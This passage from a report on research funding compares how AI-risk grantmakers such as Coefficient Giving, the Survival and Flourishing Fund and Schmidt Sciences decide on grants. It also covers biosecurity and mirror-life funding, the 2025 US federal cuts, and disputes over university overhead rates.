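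This allows quick decisions. Coefficient Giving approved the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after their first conversation. It offers this as an example of its speed, so the average is probably longer. An officer who knows the subject can also fund work that would confuse a panel of reviewers from several disciplines. But a group's chances depend heavily on the opinion of one or two people.

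Coefficient Giving also says that staff time is the main thing that stops it from doing more. That may put small university projects at a disadvantage, because staff might need nearly as long to investigate a $200,000 grant as a $2 million one. They would then have good reason to favour organisations that can use the larger amount.

Tallinn's fund instead asks a group of people it calls recommenders to say how much good each extra dollar would do. Applicants first need a "speculation grant", an advance from someone in a separate group whose members each have their own budget. This group has about 40 people and a combined budget of about $20 million, according to a copy of the fund's page in the Longterm Wiki. The fund later adjusts these budgets based on the full round, which gives the people making advances a reason to choose applicants the recommenders will also like.

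The recommenders must at least skim every application that has received an advance. For each one they assess, they draw a curve showing the value of each additional dollar, which normally falls as the grant grows. They discuss the applications with one another and revise their curves. A computer program then uses the curves to divide the money.

Suppose a recommender has $100,000 to divide between two applicants, A and B. The recommender values the first dollar to A at 10 points and the first dollar to B at 6. The value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $100,000 for A and $120,000 for B. If *a* and *b* are the grants in thousands of dollars, another dollar is worth 10 − *a*/10 points at A and 6 − *b*/20 points at B.

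The program gives each dollar to the applicant where it is worth more. A gets the first $40,000, after which another dollar is worth 6 points at either applicant. B then gets two dollars for every dollar A gets, because the value of money falls half as fast at B. When the $100,000 runs out, A has $60,000 and B has $40,000, and another dollar would be worth 4 points at either.

Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, based on how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. The more he trusts a recommender, the more of the budget they control. He also has the final say and can change the result or make other grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve recommenders in 2025, with six on the main track and three on each of the smaller fairness and freedom tracks. One of the six was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to raise money for FHI and CSER.

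The fund says that this method tends to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are not. Cornell's $170,000, for example, came entirely from the three recommenders on the fairness track, and the other two tracks gave it nothing. On an expert panel, by contrast, one doubter can block a bid. But the fund's method can also give money to an odd or weak project that has one enthusiastic supporter. The fund marks recommendations that other recommenders publicly opposed, of which there were two in 2025.

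In a public call with expert review, the funder first lists the questions it wants studied. Schmidt Sciences, for example, published a three-part research agenda on why AI systems learn the wrong goals, how to measure and change what they learn, and how to oversee systems more capable than people. Researchers choose a funding level and submit a proposal by the deadline. Staff and outside reviewers judge the proposal's fit with the agenda, its scientific quality, its likely effect and the team, and whether the plan and budget are realistic.

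Schmidt Sciences also lists common reasons for rejecting proposals. Some proposals have no clear focus. Some applicants propose a new test of AI systems without explaining why the result would mean anything, and others promise to "explore" a topic without describing an experiment. As in Musk's 2015 competition, applicants don't have to show that AI risk is worth studying. But the agenda is for technical research, so CSER's broad plan for a science of existential risk wouldn't fit.

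| Route | Who decides | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, programme officer | the officer and usually one other person | 12 days in one case that the funder chose to publicise |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, advance | someone with a budget for advances | most recipients get the money within a month of approval |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, full round | recommenders, then Tallinn | six to eight months, with payment afterwards |
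| Schmidt Sciences, public call | staff and outside reviewers | deadline in May 2026, decision due that summer |

These times don't all start at the same point. Coefficient Giving counts from the first conversation, while a Schmidt applicant has already spent weeks or months on a proposal by the deadline. The fund's advances are also fairly small. The Cornell laboratory's was $40,000, which would help keep someone employed until the full round ended but wouldn't pay for a new team.

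A quick funding decision helps a university centre less than it helps an independent nonprofit, because the centre still has to wait for the university to accept the award and set up an account. A nonprofit of the same size could sign the agreement itself and advertise a job the next day. That could be one reason donors in a hurry give so little to universities, although a good nonprofit might attract the money even without this advantage.

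### How much depends on one donor

A rough estimate for 2025 can start with the two donors that publish totals. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an independent breakdown of Tallinn's round, puts the AI share at 86 per cent, or about $30 million. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million, about 92 per cent of the combined amount.

This is almost certainly too high as a share of all funding, because it leaves out companies, governments, Schmidt Sciences and every smaller donor. If those funders gave a total of $100 million, Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 73 per cent, and if they gave about $320 million, it would fall to half. The $351 million may also be incomplete, because its description doesn't mention research on AI policy, which Coefficient Giving also funds. Including that research would raise the share.

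A plausible range for 2025 is therefore about 60 to 90 per cent, but the lower end relies on a guess about how much was given by funders who publish no comparable figure. The dependence probably increased in 2026. If Coefficient Giving commits $1 billion and Tallinn $40 million, everyone else would have to give $960 million to bring Coefficient Giving's share down to half.

The estimate for university research alone is much less certain. If Coefficient Giving gave universities 1.7 per cent of its money, the same share as Tallinn's fund did, they received about $6 million from it in 2025, little more than one large Schmidt grant. Schmidt Sciences or a government could then easily be a bigger source. If Coefficient Giving gave them 20 per cent, they received about $70 million, and it would dominate funding for university research on AI risk.

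Adding up the published grants wouldn't show who pays for university research on AI risk. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a comparison of funders, uses Coefficient Giving's public grants, and its author doesn't know the total of the non-public ones. Some grants to nonprofits also pay for work at universities, and funders sometimes support the same project, as Open Philanthropy and the NSF did. A good estimate would need the universities' records of what they received.

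Twelve people helped choose the grants in Tallinn's 2025 round, but he supplied all the money, so having several assessors doesn't make a group's funding safer. A large donor can disappear quickly, as the FTX Future Fund did when it collapsed in 2022. Tallinn's fund tries to bring in other donors through matching funds, which made up about $9.7 million of the round, or 28 per cent. The Toronto laboratory, for example, gets $51,000 of its $101,000 only if it raises the same amount elsewhere. This reduces a group's dependence on Tallinn, provided that the matching money doesn't come from Coefficient Giving.

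### Students and single professors

Donors can also pay for research on AI risk in an ordinary department, without a centre. A computer science professor normally has a permanent salary, an office and a grants team nearby, so a donor only has to pay for a student, a postdoc or some computing time.

The simplest form of funding is a PhD fellowship. For five years, the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* cover tuition and fees and pay a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada. They also include a $10,000 fund for expenses such as travel and computing. The student can work in any suitable department, and the funding lasts longer than most of the grants that paid for FHI and CSER.

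The programme is small, however. Its page lists fifteen fellows. Eight began in 2022, three in 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025. Six of the fifteen were at Berkeley, which houses the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Berkeley also has one of the world's best-known computer science departments, so it might have attracted many of them without the centre. But a student who wants to study AI risk still needs a supervisor who can judge the work, and a university where nobody already studies the subject may have few such supervisors.

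The Future of Life Institute requires applicants for its postdoctoral fellowship to find a mentor, usually a professor, who promises in writing to support their research on AI risk, according to *Future of Life Institute*, published by Harvard University. The institute pays for the researcher, and the university has to provide the mentor's time.

A gift to one professor's group gives the professor more choice in how to spend it. The Cornell gift was general support for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab, so she could use it for a student one year and computing the next. The $170,000 would cover a little over four years of stipends at the Future of Life Institute's rate, before tuition. It could fund a new project at a small laboratory, though it would be a modest addition to the budget of a centre with nine researchers.

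One researcher, Zhijing Jin, has moved from a donor's fellowship to a university post. She was a student when she became one of the fellows who began in 2022, and she is now an assistant professor at Toronto. The Survival and Flourishing Fund included her laboratory and Rada Mihalcea's at Michigan in its published suggestions for other donors. The staff of FHI rarely moved from donor funding to university funding as Jin did. Computer scientists have many more chances to do so than philosophers of existential risk, because universities hire them to teach a large and popular subject.

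Fellowships still depend on the donor's plans. The Future of Life Institute will not accept applications for any of its fellowships in the autumn of 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and it has not said when it will decide.

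## Who pays for research on risks from synthetic biology?

Governments fund research on dangerous diseases to protect public health and defend against biological weapons, and they did so long before synthetic biology existed. A virologist who studies how an infection spreads can therefore apply to an established public programme. AI safety had no such programme when FHI started. A much smaller group of researchers, who study how people might misuse synthetic biology or how bad an engineered pandemic could be, has depended on a few foundations, much as FHI and CSER did.

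The two sources of money differ greatly in size. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research. About a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget pays for work on emerging infections and biodefence, according to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* (2026). That is roughly $2.2 billion a year. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists more than $260 million in over 140 grants since about 2015. NIAID spends that much on emerging infections and biodefence in about six weeks. But its money goes to studying pathogens, tracking them and developing treatments, so a policy researcher would probably find little to apply for.

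### Ten years of Sloan money

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity, started a biosecurity programme in 2000, a year before the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, and spent $44.1 million on it over ten years. It paid for bioterrorism training at Interpol, work on the American government's Ready.gov campaign, and a National Academies report on biological research that terrorists could exploit. It also supported the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's Center for Biosecurity, which is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

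Sloan credits its programme with drawing attention to biological threats, and points out that US government funding for biodefence grew by more than 2,000 per cent between 2000 and 2010. It is hard to say how much of this growth Sloan caused, because the anthrax letters, which killed five people, would have raised spending anyway.

The Sloan Foundation spent nearly $10 million on a second programme, on synthetic biology, between 2005 and 2014. It paid the J. Craig Venter Institute for a report on how to govern making genomes, the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington for work on whether existing rules were adequate, and the Hastings Center for research on ethics. None of the three is a university. When Sloan left the field, it made final grants for a forum at the National Academy of Sciences, a leadership programme and a plan for an institute of synthetic biology. These grants were useful to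 the field as a whole, but the earlier grantees presumably still had to find another funder.

The US government funded work on some of the same questions through an engineering centre. In 2006 the National Science Foundation (NSF) began to fund the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, which Berkeley led. One strand, called Human Practices, employed social scientists to work alongside the engineers on ethics, security and the wider effects of the technology. The anthropologist Paul Rabinow, who helped to lead it, gave up the role after disagreements within the centre. The NSF normally supports such centres for about ten years, so this funding was temporary too. The social scientists' budget also depended on the success of an engineering project.

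### The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security

After Sloan's programme ended, the centre relied heavily on US government grants and contracts. It also received unrestricted money from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, which it was then part of. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) says that, under government funding, senior staff spent much of their time raising funds and managing contracts, and the centre had less freedom to choose its projects or speak candidly about policy. Open Philanthropy thought the centre had strongly influenced policy around 2001 but saw less clear evidence of influence in recent years. It blamed this on the centre's funding and the government's declining interest in biosecurity. Open Philanthropy was explaining its largest biosecurity grant, so it had a reason to stress the faults of other funding, although the centre's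 staff reviewed the text.

The grant was for $16 million over three years, or about $5.3 million a year. That matched the centre's existing budget, yet Open Philanthropy expected the budget to rise only to about $8 million. About $1.5 million a year would let staff stop taking on projects they considered less important. Another $1.3 million would partly replace the medical centre funding that the group had lost by moving to Johns Hopkins. The remaining $2.5 million or so would pay for direct project costs and new staff, including a communications director and a grants manager. The centre would then depend on Open Philanthropy for about two-thirds of its budget.

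The centre planned to spend about a third of its money and staff time on global catastrophic risks and the rest on general health security. Open Philanthropy accepted this because the same systems serve both purposes. A network that detects a small outbreak early may also stop a much larger one.

| Award to the centre | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $16.0 million | three years | $5.3 million |
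| 2019 | $20.2 million | three years | $6.7 million |
| 2023 | $10.0 million | three years | $3.3 million |

Open Philanthropy revised the 2019 amount in July 2022. If the money also had to cover a fourth year, the average was closer to $5 million a year. Either way, the next award was much smaller, and Open Philanthropy gave no reason in its short announcement. Three years of funding from 2023 would support the centre until 2026.

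Open Philanthropy also gave the centre smaller sums for training. It says one grant of $1.86 million paid for four doctoral students for four years each, four master's students for a year each, some faculty time and a junior administrator. Including two awards for early-career professionals, the centre's grants total about $48.5 million, a little under a fifth of what Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, says its biosecurity fund has given.

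The centre has at least one other private source of funding. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grantmaker, advised an outside donor to give the centre $1,076,000 in general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*. For one year, this would cover about a third of the drop in Open Philanthropy's yearly support.

Other university groups have received much less. Georgetown's Center for Global Health Science and Security got $1.2 million in 2020, which Longterm Wiki's *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security* describes as another year of funding at its existing level. In March 2025, Brown University's Pandemic Center got $450,000 and the MIT Media Lab got $264,000, according to *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* by Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Coefficient Giving's grants.

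Coefficient Giving has also asked for proposals on physical defences, including cleaner indoor air, protective equipment, fast diagnostic tests and ultraviolet light that kills germs. It prefers projects that people could deploy at scale. An engineering department might do well in this competition. A policy centre at Georgetown or Brown would need an engineering partner for most of the work.

### What a laboratory adds to the bill

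The risk centres at Oxford and Cambridge spent little to enter this field. In 2014 Oxford's FHI wanted about £600,000 more before it would hire someone in synthetic biology. With about £3 million, Beckstead recorded, it would have carried out very detailed evaluations of particular risks, including synthetic biology, nuclear war and surveillance. Cambridge's CSER gained biosecurity colleagues without recruiting them itself, through a collaboration with the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College, one of the university's self-governing colleges. Catherine Rhodes, CSER's new executive director, took charge of the collaboration in a reorganisation that she and Ó hÉigeartaigh announced with the centre's funding for 2019 to 2024. Ó hÉigeartaigh took over CSER's joint work on AI.

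The cost of a researcher who works at a desk is fairly easy to estimate. Beckstead put it at about £55,000 a year for FHI, covering salary, pension, national insurance, office rent and bare essentials, and including £8,000 that Oxford charged for its services. Travel, workshops and a share of administrators' and supervisors' time raised the total to about £77,000.

A researcher who does experiments needs nearly all of this, plus a wet laboratory (a room for handling chemicals and living material). The university must provide benches, plumbing, special ventilation and secure storage. The project also needs safety cabinets, freezers and supplies that have to be replaced as they are used, and often a technician to look after them. Some of this equipment outlasts the grant and still needs service contracts and repairs after the money stops.

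Experiments also need safety approval. A university committee normally reviews work with engineered organisms or dangerous pathogens before it starts, and may ask for changes to the plan, the room or staff training. Few universities have a laboratory at the highest of the four containment levels, where staff often wear suits with their own air supply, so a group that needs one may have to work with an institute that has one. Late approval, like slow hiring, leaves less time for research under a fixed-term grant, but the group is already paying its staff while it waits for approval.

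Open Philanthropy gave the University of Utah $385,000 for research on drugs against henipaviruses, a group that includes the deadly Nipah virus. It gave CSIRO, the Australian government's research agency, about $779,000 for work on the same viruses, and KU Leuven in Belgium $3.55 million for research on influenza drugs. At the exchange rate in Beckstead's notes, the Utah grant would have paid for one FHI researcher for three years, and the Leuven grant for nearly 28 years.

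The comparison is rough, because prices have risen since 2014 and the grants aren't broken down into staff, space and equipment. A large policy centre can also cost more than a small laboratory project, as the Johns Hopkins budget shows. But $400,000 can pay for several years of one person's policy research, while it may cover only a small part of a laboratory programme. A donor that caps overheads at 10 per cent, as Schmidt Sciences does for AI, would also leave the university with more overheads to pay itself for a laboratory than for an office.

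### Who paid to find out whether mirror life is dangerous

Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things mostly use only one form of each. "Mirror life", which nobody has made, would be an organism made from the opposite forms. Some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and that it could spread through people, animals, plants and soil.

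Public funders paid for early steps towards making mirror life. In 2019 the NSF awarded $3 million to a team that planned to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Public funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology, according to Ornes' *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026). John Glass, a synthetic biologist who was at the NSF's 2019 planning workshop, recalls that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists attended.

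Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt's group at the MIT Media Lab. Someone on Open Philanthropy's biosecurity staff had suggested looking into mirror life, Ornes writes, and Esvelt started reading about it. In February 2022 he took his concerns to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists to find a flaw in his reasoning, and none of them could. Kate Adamala, who had shared the NSF grant, later joined the group. In December 2024 its members published a warning about mirror life in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report.

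Esvelt's foundation funding let him follow an uncertain idea for years, across several disciplines, before there was anything to publish. A panel of synthetic biologists might well have rejected a proposal to spend three years looking for reasons not to make mirror cells. Universities also supported this work, since they already employed many of the experts who tested the argument and paid for much of their time.

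Some scientists still think the danger is exaggerated. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that creating a mirror organism is far beyond present science, and that parts of the research could lead to useful drugs. Other critics want experiments on how immune systems react to mirror molecules, which would need laboratory funding. Several large philanthropies, including Sloan, have announced that they won't finance research leading to a mirror microbe. Funders will therefore have to distinguish experiments that would help measure the risk from those that would bring a mirror organism closer.

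The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that some of the scientists helped to found, has supported much of the work since 2024. Coefficient Giving supports the fund, as do donors whose grants are listed in Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* records a 2024 grant for scientists to discuss the threat from mirror bacteria, ten years after Sloan closed its synthetic biology programme. The fund sponsored a workshop at the National Academies. According to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), the fund and an NIH grant each covered part of the cost of a meeting that Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, held for more than 125 people.

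The sums are still small. James Smith, the fund's director, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that probably about ten people worked full-time on the risks of mirror bacteria. If each cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $2 million a year. Smith also cited estimates that making mirror life would cost $500 million to $1 billion.

### The American cuts since 2025

In 2020 NIAID set up the Centers for Research in Emerging Infectious Diseases (CREID), a network that studied how viruses pass from wildlife to people. NIAID planned to spend about $82 million on the network over five years, or about $1.6 million a year for each of its ten centres. Most private grants run for a shorter term. The NIH had planned to renew the network in 2025.

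The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended its funding for the Centers for Research in Emerging Infectious Diseases (CREID) network. One centre received an order dated 6 June 2025 saying that officials had "deemed" the network's research "unsafe for Americans". The order did not explain the danger, according to a *Science* report reproduced in Paul's Newsline's *Trump administration continues its assault on science* (2025). *NIH’s termination of the CREID network ended UWARN* (2026), published by GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for global health research, describes how the University of Washington lost support for a group that linked laboratories in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and South America. GHTC also records the end of funding for a centre at the University of California, Davis, which studied how viruses emerge at the edges of forests. Washington University in St. Louis and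 Washington State University led two more of the centres, according to GHTC's *NIH’s termination of the CREID network ended CREID-ESP* (2026) and *NIH’s termination of the CREID network ended CREID-ECA* (2026).

These centres worked on natural outbreaks, so counting their whole budget as research on synthetic biology would be wrong. But doctors may not know at first whether a new virus came from an animal or a laboratory, and they would need many of the same tests and experts either way. STAT's *NIH cuts weakened network primed to respond to outbreaks like Ebola* reports that the former centres were unable to help when Ebola and hantaviruses later caused outbreaks.

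NIAID is now moving away from the whole subject. Early in 2026 its staff were told to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its web pages, and employees expected a review of the grants in both areas. The NIH's director said the institute would focus more on basic immunology and on infections that currently affect Americans. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told *Nature* that few other federal agencies have the budget or facilities for basic research on these threats.

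The NIH's total budget does not show the delays in its funding. Congress refused the 41 per cent cut that the Trump administration proposed for 2026, but the NIH committed its money about 44 days later than usual in the 2025 fiscal year and was still 42 days behind in early July 2026, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved* (2026). By then, three-quarters of the way through the fiscal year, it had committed only about half of its budget. A former NIH official said that awards she had approved came back because the health department, the budget office or the White House had stopped them in an extra review. A laboratory can run out of money during such a delay even if the grant eventually arrives.

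Federal funding cuts have hit Johns Hopkins, home of the Center for Health Security, especially hard. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Funding Cuts Put Lifesaving Research at Risk* (2025) reports that the university lost 1,975 jobs abroad and 247 in the United States when grants from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, ended. The Banner reports that the university's researchers received 43 per cent less federal money for new and continuing research in 2025, a loss of more than $500 million. These figures cover far more than biosecurity and don't show the centre's own losses.

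Some groups have found funders outside the federal government. Sentinel, a project to track pathogens in Africa, is based at the Broad Institute of Harvard and MIT and has no connection with the grantmaker Sentinel Bio. Jordan and Yao (2025) report that it won $100 million from the MacArthur Foundation, which will help it continue despite federal cutbacks. *Trump cuts send one of Maryland's leading vaccine centers scrambling* reports that a vaccine centre at the University of Maryland has also begun to rely more on non-federal money. The centre has 90 active grants, so it can lose several without closing.

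### Is a government budget safer than a donor?

Before 2025, government funding looked safer than private funding. Sloan left biosecurity after ten years, while NIAID kept funding it and gave the CREID centres renewable five-year terms. Because the NIH was so large, unsuccessful applicants could also reapply or try a related programme, and no private donor in this field offered as many chances.

The cuts show that a research group can lose its funding even when its funding agency's budget is secure. Congress protected the NIH's total budget, but the administration could still end a network or drop a subject. An immunologist who studies pandemic viruses may be able to switch to allergies, which NIAID now favours, but a policy centre that exists to prevent pandemics can't change its subject so easily.

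Private funding has fallen by similar proportions. Open Philanthropy's 2023 award to the Johns Hopkins centre was half the size of the previous one, while federal research money across the university fell by 43 per cent in 2025. The timing of the smaller award was less disruptive, because it came after the earlier grant's three-year term, whereas the CREID centres had to stop work. Private funding can also end abruptly, as it did when the FTX Future Fund collapsed.

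A university may be more willing to help a research team that loses federal money than one that loses a private donor. According to Granted AI, a company that helps applicants find grants, in June 2026 Johns Hopkins announced a fund of $60 million a year for two years for staff, students and research teams that had lost federal grants or were waiting for them. The yearly amount is at most 12 per cent of the reported loss in 2025, but it could keep a team together until another grant arrives. On this description, a team that had lost a private donor wouldn't qualify.

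European public funders may also pay for this research. According to DevelopmentAid, a 2026 Horizon Europe call covers ways of preventing terrorists from misusing synthetic biology. Applicants must form a consortium, which universities can join, and fundsforNGOs gives the deadline as 5 November 2026.

A research group is probably safest with both public and private funders, provided it could survive losing either. Donors could replace federal money for a few policy centres, which cost a few million dollars a year each, but not for the laboratories. Replacing even a tenth of what NIAID spends on emerging infections and biodefence would take about $220 million a year, which is most of what Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund has ever given.

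## Why do universities seldom pay, and what would a permanent post cost?

A donor who pays for a researcher rarely pays all the overheads of the post. The shortfall is small for one person, but it adds up at a centre where almost everyone depends on a grant.

### What a donor's researcher costs the university

According to its 2014 figures, FHI needed £55,000 to employ a researcher for a year, including Oxford's £8,000 infrastructure charge. Travel, events and support from other staff brought the total to £77,000, so a donor who gave £55,000 would have left FHI to find the other £22,000.

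Neither figure was the full economic cost. Beckstead records that research council posts required full economic costing, which made a researcher-year "considerably more expensive", but that FHI could usually get it waived for posts that philanthropists funded. The waiver reduced the donor's bill, but Oxford still had to run its libraries and central offices, and it had to use other income for whatever the £8,000 didn't cover.

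Beckstead does not give the full economic cost of an FHI post, but national averages suggest how far funding can fall short of that cost. The Office for Students publishes the share of full economic cost that universities in England and Northern Ireland recover from each kind of funder.

| Source of research funding | Share of full cost recovered, 2024-25 |
|---|---|
| Government departments other than the research councils | 78.3% |
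| Industry, including overseas charities | 76.5% |
| Research councils | 69.8% |
| British charities | 55.8% |
| European Union | 55.7% |

If FHI's £55,000 had covered 55.8 per cent of the full cost, that cost would have been almost £99,000, and Oxford would have contributed about £44,000 a year. That figure is probably too high for a philosopher, because the average for charities includes a lot of laboratory medical research and FHI paid rent for its offices. But even half that amount would have been a substantial subsidy for an institute with nine researchers.

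The research councils' rate is also well below the 80 per cent they can pay. This may be because a project takes more of a professor's time than the budget allowed, or because salaries rise after the award. The rate for industry is a poor guide to what American foundations pay, because it combines their grants with contracts from companies, which can afford to pay more.

Sponsored projects, doctoral training and the universities' own research together left a gap of about £7.6 billion. The block grant covered £2.1 billion of this, and universities had to find the other £5.5 billion elsewhere. Their largest surplus came from teaching overseas students and others without public funding, but at £3.6 billion it was too small to cover the remainder.

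Donors can reasonably object that full economic cost overstates what a university spends on an extra researcher. One more philosopher adds little to the cost of a library, and Oxford would have repaired its roofs without FHI. The full cost also includes a margin for future investment, which was 7.3 per cent of the total in 2024-25. A university that accepts £77,000 for a researcher may well gain more than it spends. The full-cost figures are also less exact than they look, because they depend partly on surveys of how academics divide their time.

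This objection is strongest for the first few posts, but a centre with twenty people needs a floor of a building, and its department may need another administrator. A professor who supervises the new researchers gets no extra salary but has less time to teach. If every funder paid only the extra cost of its own project, nobody would pay for the building.

### Overheads on American grants

Each American university negotiates an overhead rate with the federal government, which federal agencies add to the eligible direct costs of its grants. At a rate of 50 per cent, a university receives up to 50 cents for overheads on each dollar of eligible direct costs. Zhang (2026), in *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*, reports that some universities have rates of 60 per cent or more, and that any university may use a rate of at least 15 per cent.

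The average overhead rate is lower than these headline rates. According to NIH (2025), its grants in the 2023 fiscal year paid about $26 billion in direct costs and $9 billion in overheads, or 35 cents for each dollar of direct costs. One reason is that the agency doesn't apply the rate to some direct costs.

Foundations usually set their own, much lower limits. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* allows universities no more than 10 per cent of direct costs, so a $110 grant can include $10 of overheads. A university that passes part of a grant to a partner can't charge overheads on that part. OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy* sets the same limit for its research grants to universities. Carnegie Mellon University's *Foundation Relations Administrative Fee Information* lists limits of 20 per cent at the Ford Foundation, 10 per cent at the Gates Foundation and zero at the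 Grable Foundation, although Grable will consider paying for administration that a project needs directly.

FHI's £8,000 charge would have slightly exceeded a 10 per cent limit. The fuller cost of a researcher was £69,000 before the charge, and 10 per cent of that is £6,900. If the funder had also treated office rent as an overhead, the excess would have been larger.

The difference is greater at an American university with a high negotiated rate.

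| Rate | Overheads on $1 million of eligible direct costs |
|---|---|
| Federal grant, at a negotiated rate of 60% | $600,000 |
| Federal grant, at the minimum rate of 15% | $150,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, at its maximum of 10% | $100,000 |

Some universities have started to resist low payments for indirect costs. Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs* describes a pilot that began on 1 November 2025 in Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and its engineering school. Under the pilot, foundation grants must include at least 15 per cent for indirect costs, calculated on everything except capital equipment. If a foundation won't pay that much, the grant's leader must cover the shortfall another way, for example by charging part of a professor's ordinary salary to the grant.

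A Coefficient Giving grant with $1 million of direct costs would fall about $50,000 short of Harvard's minimum. A professor could perhaps cover the gap by moving some salary onto the grant, if the funder agreed. A centre whose staff all depend on grants would find this harder, because it has few university salaries to move.

### The dispute over a 15 per cent cap

In February 2025 the NIH announced that it would pay no more than 15 per cent in overheads, whatever rate a university had negotiated. It expected to save $4 billion and planned to spend this on the direct costs of research, according to Higher Ed Dive's *NIH cap on indirect research costs struck down on appeal*. The Departments of Energy and Defense and the National Science Foundation then announced similar caps.

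States, universities and medical associations sued. Courts issued injunctions against all four caps, so negotiated rates did not change in 2025, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026). In January 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the NIH cap broke both the department's regulations and a condition Congress had attached to its funding. The administration did not take the case to the Supreme Court and dropped its appeals over the other three agencies' caps.

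Critics of federal overheads had already used foundations' low rates as an argument. According to the appeals court's account, quoted in Law&Crime's *Trump admin cannot strip billions in funding from NIH research grants*, the first Trump administration proposed a 10 per cent cap in 2017 and said that it would bring the NIH closer to the rates that private foundations paid. Congress rejected the plan and added the funding condition that later defeated the 15 per cent cap.

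The comparison is somewhat persuasive, since universities do accept foundation grants that pay overheads at 10 per cent. But they may be able to do so only because the government pays a higher rate. Suppose a university's overheads are 60 per cent of direct costs, and it has $9 million of direct costs on federal grants and $1 million on foundation grants. Of its $6 million in overheads, the government pays $5.4 million and the foundations pay $100,000, which leaves the university to find $500,000.

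If the government also paid only 15 per cent, its contribution would fall to $1.35 million and the university would have to cover $4.55 million, about nine times as much. The university would probably examine any new foundation grant much more closely. A federal cap could therefore hurt even a risk centre with no federal money, because its university would have less to spend on the costs its donors don't cover.

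The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) took a less direct approach in a rule it proposed in May 2026. Zhang reports that the rule would leave negotiated rates alone but have agencies prefer universities with lower rates when applications were otherwise equal. It would also stop grants from covering journal subscriptions and publication costs unless the agency gave permission. Political appointees would make the decisions.

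In September Congress barred OMB from finalising the rule before 11 December (Lieberman, 2026, *Averting a Shutdown, Congress Punts Federal Spending Decisions to December*). The ban didn't cover other agencies, and more than 100 organisations have complained that the National Science Foundation and the Education Department proposed similar rules anyway (Knott, 2026, *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*). In November, *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (AIBS, 2026) urged biologists to write to their representatives before the ban expired.

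### Why a centre has a weak claim on the core budget

A university might hesitate over a grant because of overheads. It could pay a centre's salaries itself but seldom does, largely because of how departments earn and divide the core budget.

King's College London's *Understanding universities costs* explains that English universities receive separate public funding for teaching, research and knowledge exchange (work with businesses and the public). Universities divide the money in different ways, but a common method is to credit each department with the fees for the students it teaches and the block grant its research has earned, then take a share for central services. A department with more students can ask for more lecturers to teach them.

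Universities have a reason to pay for teaching posts even when the students don't bring in a surplus. Publicly funded teaching, which includes the teaching of most British undergraduates, recovered only 89.7 per cent of its full cost in England and Northern Ireland in 2024-25. But if a department loses its only lecturer in logic, its students may be unable to finish their degree. A research centre without undergraduates can lose its only specialist in engineered pandemics without disrupting any teaching.

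Research assessment gives a centre a somewhat better claim on university money. British universities submit their research to a national exercise, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), whose results help determine the block grant. In the 2021 exercise, Cambridge used CSER's work as evidence of influence outside the university. Its case study, published by the REF, describes how CSER helped newer research organisations and worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, on biosecurity policy.

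But the money earned this way goes to the university, and the centre may see little of it. The university submits work by subject, so a good paper by a biologist at CSER might strengthen a biology department. The exercise also generally excludes research-only staff who don't lead their own research, so a postdoc on somebody else's project may write influential papers without adding to the staff count that partly determines the grant.

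Hiring plans are another obstacle. Suppose a philosophy department loses two professors to retirement and can afford one replacement. Its members might want someone who can teach ethics or keep up the department's reputation in ancient philosophy. A specialist in catastrophic risk would have to be the best candidate by those standards. At a centre that covers several subjects, each department can reasonably expect another to pay.

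FHI was part of a philosophy faculty, but it also employed people who worked on computer science and biology, and few of its staff taught the faculty's students. The faculty would have had to give up posts in philosophy to take them on. The faculty later froze FHI's hiring even when FHI had the money to hire.

Money is tighter now, which makes new posts harder to win. Universities in England and Northern Ireland spent £243 million on restructuring in 2024-25, 47 per cent more than the year before. The number of overseas students on their taught postgraduate courses fell by 14.7 per cent. A department that is losing posts will probably defend the ones it has before asking for a new one in catastrophic risk.

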